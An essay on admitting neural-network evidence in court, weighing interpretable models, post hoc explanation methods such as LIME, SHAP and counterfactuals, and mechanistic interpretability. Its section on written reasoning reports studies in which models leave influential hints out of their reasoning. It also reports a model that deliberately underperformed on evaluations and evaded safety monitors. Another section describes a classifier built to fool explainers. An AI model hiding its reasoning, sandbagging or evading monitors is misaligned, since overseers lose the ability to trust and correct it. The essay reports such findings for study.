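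The argument depends on a system being able to receive the right input, run correctly and still give a wrong answer. Abraham Meltzer, a judge, gives two examples in *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* (2024). ResNet-50, a neural network that names what a photograph shows, labeled a dragonfly on a woven mat as a manhole cover and a squirrel beside a small fountain as a sea lion, each time with 99% confidence. Anyone who looks at the photographs can see the mistakes, but a person could not find them by retracing the network's billions of operations. The accused may face much the same task if a network matches his face to a video too blurred for the jurors to judge for themselves.

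These examples show that a network can be confident and wrong, but not how often, because the researchers who collected the photographs were looking for ones that image classifiers get wrong. Meltzer plausibly suggests that the network relied on the texture of the background. An expert could test that idea by changing the background and running the network again, so it is too strong to say that nobody can ever find out why a network made a mistake. But someone must already suspect a mistake to run the test, and in a disputed identification nobody can confirm that suspicion just by looking.

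Garrett and Rudin also go too far when they write that the defense will have nothing with which to challenge an AI result unless the system is a glass box. A defense expert could show that the network often fails on blurred images, or that its answer changes when someone crops the video slightly. But the accused may have no way to prove that it failed in their particular case. Whether that is enough to exclude the output depends on how much a court should demand. The Federal Judicial Center's manual for judges suggests a lower standard, which is whether the fact-finder understands the system's strengths, limitations and risks, such as bias. A jury could understand all of those without knowing why the system produced a given output.

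Excluding an output from trial also leaves the police free to use it to find a suspect. In *Geiger v. State* (2017), a Maryland appeals court held that the reliability of a computerized identification did not matter, because it only gave the investigator a lead. Garrett and Rudin reply that if the FBI paid millions of dollars to secret informants, judges and the public would want to know whether the informants were reliable, even if they never testified. They therefore want legislation that covers investigations as well as trials. According to The Regulatory Review, ten states restrict police use of facial recognition, but none requires the system to be interpretable.

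### Witnesses that cannot answer questions

The argument appeals partly because a machine cannot take the stand. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, examines what this means for the law of evidence. She starts from the reasons for distrusting a person's out-of-court statement: the speaker may have been insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken about what they saw. Although a machine does not lie or forget, its design may cause false results, its output may be imprecise, or its analysis of an event may be wrong. Roth calls these *black box dangers*.

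Courts have mostly not treated machines as witnesses. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, prosecuted in the United States for illegal reentry, said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors responded with a Google Earth image showing a marker that the program had placed at GPS coordinates north of the border. In 2015, a federal appeals court said that the marker was a "clear assertion" and would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand. Because a program had placed it, however, the court held that the rules on authentication provided enough protection. The software was not a neural network, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

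Roth argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, and that an expert who merely reads out its result may create only "a veneer of scrutiny", leaving the real source of the information untested. That is a reason to be wary of rules that depend on whether an expert testifies, as the proposed Rule 707 does. Yet she rejects a general rule of exclusion. The hearsay rule relies on the oath and cross-examination, which do not suit machines, and people turned to machine evidence partly because human witnesses are so fallible. She instead proposes safeguards that do not require anyone to be able to read a network's weights. She would let the opponent use the machine before trial and try different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Her other proposals include disclosure of the machine's earlier outputs, jury instructions and a corroboration requirement.

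Two other evidence scholars, Cheng and Nunn, go further and doubt that cross-examination is the right model. Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019) reports their example of a laboratory that treats every sample the same way. They argue that questioning the analyst who handled one sample adds little, so the parties should examine the laboratory's procedures. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply, Roth welcomes their methods but rejects the division between people and processes, because the same methods would also help juries assess human testimony.

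If Roth or Cheng and Nunn are right, a party can contest an unexplained output, and the second step of the argument fails. But I expect Cheng's analogy to be weaker for networks than for laboratories, so I think the step still has some force.

ResNet-50 applies the same arithmetic to every photograph, but it is much less reliable on some photographs than on others.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

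The second argument for exclusion is that courts would lose little by it, because developers could replace most black boxes with interpretable models that are just as accurate. Garrett and Rudin distinguish prediction problems that use tables of facts, such as a person's age and number of convictions, from those that use raw data, such as images, sound recordings and long texts. They report that most modern methods, including those that produce very simple models, are about equally accurate on tables, but they accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data.

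Their best-known example for tables is a comparison with COMPAS, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). COMPAS can use up to 137 inputs. In work published in 2018, Rudin and four colleagues had a learning algorithm search for a short list of rules that predicts whether a person will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for anyone who meets at least one of three conditions:

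- more than three prior crimes
- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior crimes

For everyone else, it predicts no rearrest. Garrett and Rudin report that this list, which fits on an index card, was as accurate as COMPAS on records of Broward County defendants collected by the news organization ProPublica. Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who studied the same county's records in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and that a formula with only two inputs did as well. The comparison is good evidence that the complexity of COMPAS did not make it more accurate, but it does not show that either method is accurate enough to decide who goes to prison.

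Rudin and two colleagues have proposed that such results occur because rearrest depends heavily on chance, which no model can predict. When chance matters that much, many different models are about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers call such a collection of models a *Rashomon set*. Rudin still held in August 2026 that black boxes are unnecessary, as shown by the title of her AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity, and why we don't need black boxes* (2026).

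There is also a reason to expect complex models to predict better. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?*, a comparison of methods on 110 data sets, notes that with large samples, predictions generally improve as a model takes in more subtle effects. The two positions differ over what a simple model misses. A more complex model can help if this is mostly faint patterns, but not if it is mostly chance. In predicting rearrest, it seems closer to chance. In identifying a face from a clear photograph, it is closer to faint patterns because the picture largely settles the answer, so the argument from chance gives little reason to expect a simple model to succeed.

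For images, Garrett and Rudin rely on a different kind of interpretable model. In a 2019 study, computer scientists built a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. It can show that it labeled a bird "red-bellied woodpecker" because one region resembles a woodpecker's red cap in a training photograph. The computer scientists report that it was as accurate as comparable black boxes. The comparison is more informative than a bare label, and a birdwatcher could dispute it. But a network still computes the resemblance using weights that nobody can read, so the display does not explain why the two regions count as similar. Success with birds also does not establish that such a network could match strangers' faces or voices as well as the best black boxes do.

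Other writers doubt that interpretable models can always match the accuracy of black boxes. Babic and Cohen (2023), who mainly criticize post hoc explanation, consider interpretable models useful where appropriate but see real trade-offs in performance. Even a post sympathetic to Rudin on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model* (2021), accepts that simple models have yet to match black boxes in some areas. The case for requiring interpretable models is therefore strong for risk scores but much weaker for recognizing faces and voices, where a court that required one might have to accept a less accurate system or none.

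A clear rule can also be wrong. The rule list predicts that a 23-year-old with two prior crimes will reoffend, but not a 24-year-old with the same record. People can read the rule and object to this cutoff or to the use of sex, but they can't tell from reading it how often its predictions are right. Garrett and Rudin accept this and want developers to validate interpretable models on separate data and publish the results.

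### People who cannot explain what they recognize

People recognize faces without being able to say how, and courts let them testify about it. If an unexplained judgment could never count as proof, judges would have to exclude most eyewitnesses. Garrett and Rudin answer that people can often give reasons, such as the red cap that identifies a bird as a woodpecker. Birdwatchers can, but few people could list the features by which they recognize a friend, and a reason given afterwards may not be what caused the recognition.

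A better answer is that a lawyer can ask a witness how far away she stood, how good the light was, and whether a police officer hinted at the right answer. Jurors also know from experience how people misrecognize each other, but few would guess that a network might mistake a dragonfly for a manhole cover. An expert on the network could answer some of the corresponding questions, about the quality of the image or the database the police searched, but jurors would need to learn which kinds of image cause errors.

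Forensic experts are a closer comparison, and their history is not reassuring. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Examiners had explained their conclusions to juries for decades, and lawyers had cross-examined them. The committee note to the 2023 version of Rule 702, reproduced in Garrett's *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and experts who use subjective methods to avoid claims of absolute certainty. When an expert cannot fully explain a judgment, the note's remedy is to measure how often such judgments are wrong. A court should demand at least as much of a network, though it would be odd to demand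 more in principle.

### Evidence that helps the accused

Excluding unexplained outputs can hurt the defendants it is meant to protect. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defense offered a video that AI software had enhanced. The judge excluded it, partly because it could lead to a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the software worked. Newsweek's opinion piece *Using AI in the Courtroom Is Problematic* suggests that this close scrutiny may reflect a pattern of courts picking apart forensic techniques when the defense offers them. Similarly, Roth (2016), in *Trial by Machine*, describes how prosecutors attack lie detector results as unreliable at trial, where usually only defendants offer them, but routinely use them in hearings on whether to revoke probation.

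Defendants sometimes ask for opaque analysis themselves. Criminal Legal News' *Black box guilty plea and uncertain truth* describes the case of Alejandro Sandoval, whom California police accused of dropping two bags of methamphetamine during a traffic stop in 2016. His lawyers requested DNA testing of the bags because they believed it would clear him. *When algorithms testify* argues for admitting software that interprets DNA mixtures, partly because it can help innocent people already in prison. This software is not a neural network, but a ban on results that nobody can explain could also exclude neural network evidence that would help innocent people.

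Meltzer would apply his ban to both sides, since he thinks the prosecution cannot challenge a mistaken output either. A rule that binds only the prosecution seems better. *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke, which Garrett directs, proposes a strong presumption in favor of interpretable AI when the government uses AI evidence against a defendant. This fits a criminal trial, in which the right of confrontation belongs to the accused and the defense needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. The defense would still have to meet the ordinary rules on reliability, under which Puloka's video was excluded. A one-sided rule also works badly when two defendants blame each other, because an output that helps one will hurt the other.

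### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the law should require a justification of the decision instead of an explanation of the model. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, or the reasons that support it. Like Brożek and colleagues, he compares systems with judges, whom nobody expects to describe the firing of their neurons. But a Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have a similar duty to justify its decision.

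He writes about consumer credit in the European Union, where a 2023 directive entitles applicants to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. On his broad reading of this right, a list of weights or a chart of influential inputs would not be enough, because most customers could not use either. The bank would have to connect the customer's circumstances to its legal and contractual grounds for refusing, in terms she could dispute.

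If the same duty applied to the bank that blocks suspicious transfers, the bank would have to tell the customer more than her transfer's score of 0.68. It would have to say, for example, that the transfer came from an unfamiliar device, that she had never paid this recipient, and that her contract lets the bank hold such payments. She could then reply that she had registered the device a week earlier. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) pursues a related idea in software by representing legal reasoning as arguments that other arguments can defeat.

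A respectable justification may hide the real cause of a decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri recount how the Dutch tax authorities looked for childcare benefit fraud with a system that was about twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. An official could probably have found some irregularity in many of those families' files and written an acceptable reason for investigating each one. Only evidence about which inputs mattered would have exposed the discrimination. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, though he recognizes that they can present false information as fact and would add a layer of logical rules to support the models. But a system that can write a convincing reason for any score makes it more likely that the real cause will stay hidden.

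The proposal would change evidence at trial less than it first appears to. A prosecutor could justify an identification by the defendant's clothes or his phone's location, and that evidence can support a conviction without the network. But the jury would still need a reason to believe the network's match.

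## The view that an output can be explained after the fact

Garrett and Rudin would replace a network that nobody can explain, and Górski would justify the decision instead. Other writers would keep the network and explain each output afterwards, without trying to work out what the weights mean. They use a separate method, usually one that changes the inputs and records how the output changes. Researchers call the result a *post hoc explanation*.

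### The case for explaining afterwards

The main attraction of explaining an output after the fact is that the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, only require submitting inputs and recording outputs, so they work on a deep network as well as on a checklist. *Explainable AI and Law* (Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research, describes post hoc methods as a way to explain opaque models "without sacrificing system performance". This matters most for faces and voices, where an interpretable model as good as the best black box may not exist.

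Post hoc explanation also lets a company keep its secrets. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, note that companies want to protect their algorithms and other people's data, and to stop applicants from manipulating the system. They propose the *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In their example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000, and reveals almost nothing else about its model.

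Such an explanation may also be what the applicant wanted. Wachter and colleagues think people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires the model's internal logic. If the applicant really earns £50,000, he now knows what to complain about. Human officials are often legally required to do no more than this. Richmond and colleagues found that authorities in Germany, France, Denmark and the UK must justify their decisions but need not give an exhaustive account of what caused them. In a 2025 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court indicated that it could be enough to state how different data would have changed the result.

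### How the methods work

LIME starts from the case in dispute and makes many altered copies of it. It runs the network on every copy and then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results. In symbols, it looks for the simple formula g that minimizes

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network and x′ stands for each altered copy in turn. The factor π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the original case, so g has to fit those best. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of inputs that g uses, which keeps the explanation short. The explanation consists of the numbers by which g multiplies the inputs. It describes the network only near this one case, and the user chooses how near.

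A *saliency map* explains an output about an image by coloring the pixels that matter most. The software finds them by calculating how the score would change with each pixel, using the same calculus that training applies to the weights. For the chest X-ray system that relied on marks at the edge of the image, a good map would highlight the edge rather than the lungs. One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up the effects along a path from a blank image to the real one. These methods use the network's weights in their calculations, so an opponent's expert needs more access than LIME requires.

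To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an input that would produce the desired output while staying as close as possible to the real one. Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring closeness by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by MADₖ, a measure of how much that input usually varies. They tried this on a small network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam scores and their race. One Black student had an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. The search found that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. A lawyer could use that sentence, and would have struggled to find it in the weights. But the answer depended on the measure of closeness. When the search did not adjust for how much each input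 varies, it still changed the student's race but barely touched the exam score, and it raised the student's grade average from 3.3 to an impossible 5.3.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this case's score and an average score. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages over every order in which they could arrive. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is

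φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. v(S) is the network's average score when the inputs in S keep their values from this case and the others take their values from a *reference population*, a group of other cases the expert chooses for comparison. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so SHAP, the usual software, normally works from a sample of them.

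Shapley values are the only way to divide credit among a model's inputs that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. But those conditions apply only after someone has fixed the value function v, which requires choosing a reference population.

### One network, two correct explanations

Take the customer who sues because the bank's system blocks transfers by people of her nationality. Suppose the system is a network with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the customer is a foreign national (A) and whether the transfer is unusually large (B). It scores a transfer 0.2 when neither is true, 0.5 for A alone, 0.3 for B alone and 0.9 for both. The bank blocks transfers that score above 0.6. She is a foreign national and her transfer was large, so the system scored it 0.9 and blocked it.

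Her expert compares her with customers to whom neither A nor B applies. Adding A first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, an increase of 0.3. Adding it after B raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, an increase of 0.6. The average of these increases, 0.45, is the Shapley value of A, her nationality. The same calculation for B, the size of the transfer, averages 0.1 and 0.4 to give 0.25. The expert testifies that her nationality contributed nearly twice as much as the size of the transfer.

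The bank's expert compares her with 24 customers who often send money abroad. Fifteen are foreign nationals who made ordinary transfers, seven are foreign nationals who made large ones, and two are citizens who made large ones. Their average score is 0.6. It would be 0.65 if all 24 were foreign nationals, and 0.85 if all 24 had made large transfers.

| | Compared with customers with neither A nor B | Compared with 24 customers who often send money abroad |
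|---|---|---|
| Average score, neither input fixed | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nationality (A) fixed as hers | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Size of transfer (B) fixed as hers | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Both fixed as hers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both experts used the same network and the same transfer, and neither made a mistake. The bank's expert attributes little of the score to nationality because 22 of the 24 people in the comparison group are also foreign nationals, so nationality hardly distinguishes her from them. That expert could truthfully testify that nationality contributed 0.05 to a score of 0.9, and jurors would probably conclude that it barely mattered.

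Her lawyer should ask the bank's expert what score the transfer would have received if she had been a citizen. The answer is 0.3, and the bank would have let the transfer through. That answer doesn't depend on a reference population, so the two experts cannot disagree about it.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which changing the reference population moved almost all the credit from one input to another. A judge could limit the problem by deciding which comparison fits the legal claim. The bank's group is a poor choice here because the customer claims that the bank treats foreigners worse than citizens, and the group contains only two citizens. The choice is harder in other disputes, where an expert could reasonably compare a rejected borrower with all applicants, with successful ones,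 or with those who earn about the same.

### Do the explanations match the network?

Researchers have looked for ways to test an explanation without relying on how convincing it sounds. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

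Plain gradient maps and a method called GradCAM changed when researchers randomized the network's weights, as they should. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave practically the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without access to the network. With Integrated Gradients, viewers could still make out a bird after the researchers randomized several layers, although the map's numerical values no longer matched the original ones. If an expert shows jurors a map that neatly traces the defendant's face, the jurors may be looking at the outline of a face and learning nothing about the identification.

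*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the task. In its experiments, each picture contained more than one object, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails one test may therefore still be useful elsewhere, but the paper concedes that nobody knows the "correct" map to compare against. Some developers now run the randomization test on their own methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows that the map depends on the weights but not that it marks the right pixels.

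*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In both methods, the credits for all the inputs must add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score. Suppose a network scores loan applicants on income alone, gives one applicant 0.7, and gives the reference population 0.5 on average. Income must then get a credit of 0.2, whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score or lower it.

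The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. For any two ways the score might respond to a change near the case, there is a network that responds in the first way and another that responds in the second, yet the input receives the same credit in both. A person who sees only the credits therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin flip at telling which way the score responds.

That guarantee covers every possible network, but real training might produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran an experiment on eight standard data sets of tables and images. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and moved each input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see how the network's score changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether a higher input would raise the score and whether the score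 was sensitive to the input. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

An expert could reasonably argue that SHAP meets *Frye* and several of the *Daubert* factors, because it has been peer reviewed and is widely used. But Rule 702 requires a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case, and popularity among data scientists is little evidence that a method is suited to the question in dispute. If the question is whether a higher income would have helped the applicant, the expert should change the income and run the network again.

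### When the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to about two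 dozen academics and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the case with a population, so their results need not match. But an expert who says only that bankruptcy was "the most important factor" has not told the jury what that phrase measures, and an opposing expert can probably find a method that ranks something else first. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and training networks so that the methods agree. The first suggestion is sensible, but the second would help a court less, because agreement is weaker evidence when a developer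 has trained the network to produce it.

Most of these experiments are several years old, and none used a network like today's largest. There is little reason to expect larger networks to be easier to explain. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes that a network is flexible enough to behave in many ways, which is truer of large networks than of small ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, adds a limit for cases where two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as an applicant's salary and the monthly deposits in her account. Equally accurate networks may rely on either one. A ranking of inputs therefore cannot place every input in order, match what each network relies on, and stay the same across networks all at once.

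That limit is less serious in a trial about one frozen network, because the parties need only a ranking that matches that network, even if a retrained one would produce another. It becomes a problem if the company has kept no copy of the version that made the decision.

### Explanations from an opponent

These methods can mislead an honest expert, and a dishonest company can exploit them, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods test a system on altered copies of real cases, and many of those copies don't look like any real person. Slack and colleagues built a program that first classifies each input as a real record or an altered copy. It then decides by race alone if the input seems real, and by a harmless feature the researchers made up if it seems altered. The program combined fixed rules with decision trees and was not a neural network,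 but LIME and SHAP treat both kinds of system the same way.

They tested it on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, the county in the COMPAS studies. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP stopped ranking race first for 84% of them. On the real records, the version built to fool LIME always gave the same answer as the racist rule, and the version built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule used two features, and the attack then succeeded 67% of the time.

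Researchers are still looking for defenses, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one. Reading the code would also have exposed this particular program, but if a company trained the same trick into a network's weights, the code might contain nothing suspicious. The simplest check is to look at real decisions. Anyone with a list of past outputs would notice that the racist rule labeled every Black defendant, and nobody else, high-risk.

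Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can influence an explanation without cheating, because it chooses the method, the settings, the reference population, and which of several equally accurate models to use. Their experiments used conventional machine-learning models, such as regression and decision trees. On credit records with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. On medical records, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations for the same patient could differ. In another test, the SHAP explanations for a breast cancer classifier that was right 96% of the time were hard to tell apart from those for a classifier trained on random labels.

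This could harm the bank's customer even if everything the bank told her was accurate. Her transfer would have scored 0.5 and gone through if it had been of ordinary size. It would also have gone through, with a score of 0.3, if she had been a citizen. The bank can send her a letter that includes only the first of these statements, and she would not know that her nationality mattered.

Bordt and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can run the system to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice, but they go too far when they add that explanations then become "useless". An examiner who faces 300 inputs cannot try every combination, and a SHAP ranking may suggest where to start, provided she then changes the input herself and sees what happens. Bordt and colleagues also write that a complicated model has no "true reason" for its decisions. The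 network did produce its output by one definite calculation, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit among the inputs.

Defenders of post hoc methods can fairly reply that much of this criticism concerns a company explaining its own system to a customer who has no access to it. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. A trial is adversarial, but its rules let each side test the other's evidence. If the customer can afford an expert, the judge can order the bank to let the expert run the system, the expert can choose a different method or population, and the lawyers can cross-examine both sides' witnesses about their choices.

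### A model's own written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and these explanations are attractive to lawyers and easy to overrate. If a user asks a model afterwards why it gave an answer, the model generates new text, and nothing ensures that this text describes the earlier calculation. Anthropic's researchers found that a model described the schoolbook method for an addition it had done another way. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is better evidence, because the model generates its answer from text that includes the reasoning. But the model can also use information that it never mentions.

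*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently made the difference, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. The experiment is a counterfactual test because the researchers changed one input and compared its effect on the answer with the model's written account.

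Those models are now well out of date, and the newest evidence is no more encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehavior. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

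OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it judges Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall. It found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, since a model that has to work through a long problem in writing has less room to leave out important steps. But it offers little reassurance in a dispute about a short decision, such as whether to reject a job application.

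Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which data passes through the same layers repeatedly, and the experts fear that other companies will extend the technique until people cannot follow a model's reasoning at all. According to Gizmodo, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had already described written reasoning in mid-2025 as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

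A court should give more weight to a factor's presence in a system's written reasoning than to its absence. Suppose a job applicant obtains the written reasoning of a system that rejected her. If it mentions her age as a drawback, that is good evidence that the system took her age into account, and the company will have trouble rebutting it. If it doesn't mention her age, that is only weak evidence that age made no difference, because the models in Anthropic's experiment usually did not mention hints that had changed their answers. In either case, her expert can test whether age mattered by submitting the same application with a different date of birth, repeating the test if the outputs vary from run to run.

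### Questions a counterfactual can answer

A counterfactual is reliable when it is used only to establish whether a particular version of a system would have given a different output if one input had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The expert must therefore be able to rerun that version on the original inputs. The changed input must also be realistic, or the test shows only how the system handles inputs that would not occur in practice. If the parties agree in advance on which changes to try and disclose all the results, neither can present only those that help its case. The other side can also repeat the experiment to check the results, which is not possible with a witness's memory.

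The most common mistake is to change one input, get the same output, and conclude that the input had no influence. If either of two inputs was enough to block a transfer, changing only one makes no difference, although the output depended on both. The expert also has to change them together. Changing one input can also mislead when other inputs carry the same information. A bank's system might ignore a customer's nationality but use her place of birth and the language of her account, so changing only the nationality field would not reveal the influence of this information.

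The test also does not establish what would have happened in the world. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent and includes no model of cause and effect. A person whose income rises by £15,000 probably has a new job too, and the bank may count a recent change of job against him. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time he applies again. When Bordt and colleagues tested counterfactuals that worked for one credit model on another model, fewer than half still worked.

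The method can only use facts that the system receives. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a medical system gets a patient's age and blood pressure but not her smoking habits. An expert could correctly report that a younger patient would have received a different diagnosis, even though smoking caused the disease.

Images are often harder to change than tables. An expert can easily cover a watermark on an X-ray and run the network again, but to find out whether poor light caused a mistaken face match, she would need a picture of the same face in better light. The opposing expert could object that the new picture differs in other ways. Even a perfect experiment would show only that the match depended on the light, and the jury would still have to decide whether the man in the video is the defendant.

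## The view that the network itself can be read

Changing a network's inputs can show which of them affected the output, but not the steps in between. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out those steps from the network's weights and its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Many of them think the weights are unreadable only because nobody has yet found the right way to look at them. If they are right, a court that has to do without an explanation today may be able to get one in a few years.

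One reason to take this view seriously is that anyone with a network's files can read every number in it, change any of them, and run the same case again, whereas a neuroscientist can record only a small part of a living brain. Another is that researchers keep finding structure inside networks that nobody put there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts some early examples. In 2014 two researchers found that the first layers of an image classifier detected edges, while later layers responded to more complicated patterns. Soon afterwards, others found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets.

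### Finding information and proving that the network uses it

The simplest tool is a *probe*. A researcher runs many inputs through a network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict some fact about the input from them. If the probe also works on new inputs, the layer contains information about that fact. This is only a correlation, because the network may never use that information. Researchers collected many such findings between 2016 and 2019, and Barez and colleagues caution that people still need to think carefully about what they prove.

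Suppose the bank adds a third input to its fraud network, coded 1 if the customer is a foreign national and 0 if not. The input feeds only a new hidden unit, C, which copies it, and the weight that connects C to the score is 0. A probe on the hidden layer will identify foreign nationals every time, yet nationality has no effect on anyone's score. An expert who testified that the network "represents" nationality would be right, but the jury would probably conclude, wrongly, that nationality affected the scores.

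*Activation patching* tests for a cause. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the calculation continue. Take the suspicious transfer, and run the network a second time as if the device had been familiar. Copying the hidden units' values from the second run into the first shows which unit made the difference:

| Values copied from the familiar-device run | Unit A | Unit B | Probability of fraud |
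|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.68 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.34 |

Most of the effect of the new device therefore passed through A. Copying any value into C would leave the probability unchanged, which the probe could not reveal.

One weakness of patching is that it can test the network on combinations of values that never occur in use. The third row does this, since no real transfer gives 0.1 for A and 0 for B. LIME and SHAP have the same problem when their altered copies resemble no real person. An opposing expert could fairly object to such a patch, though the objection is weaker when several patches give consistent results.

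### Sorting activations into features

In a large network, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. Changing one unit then disturbs several concepts.

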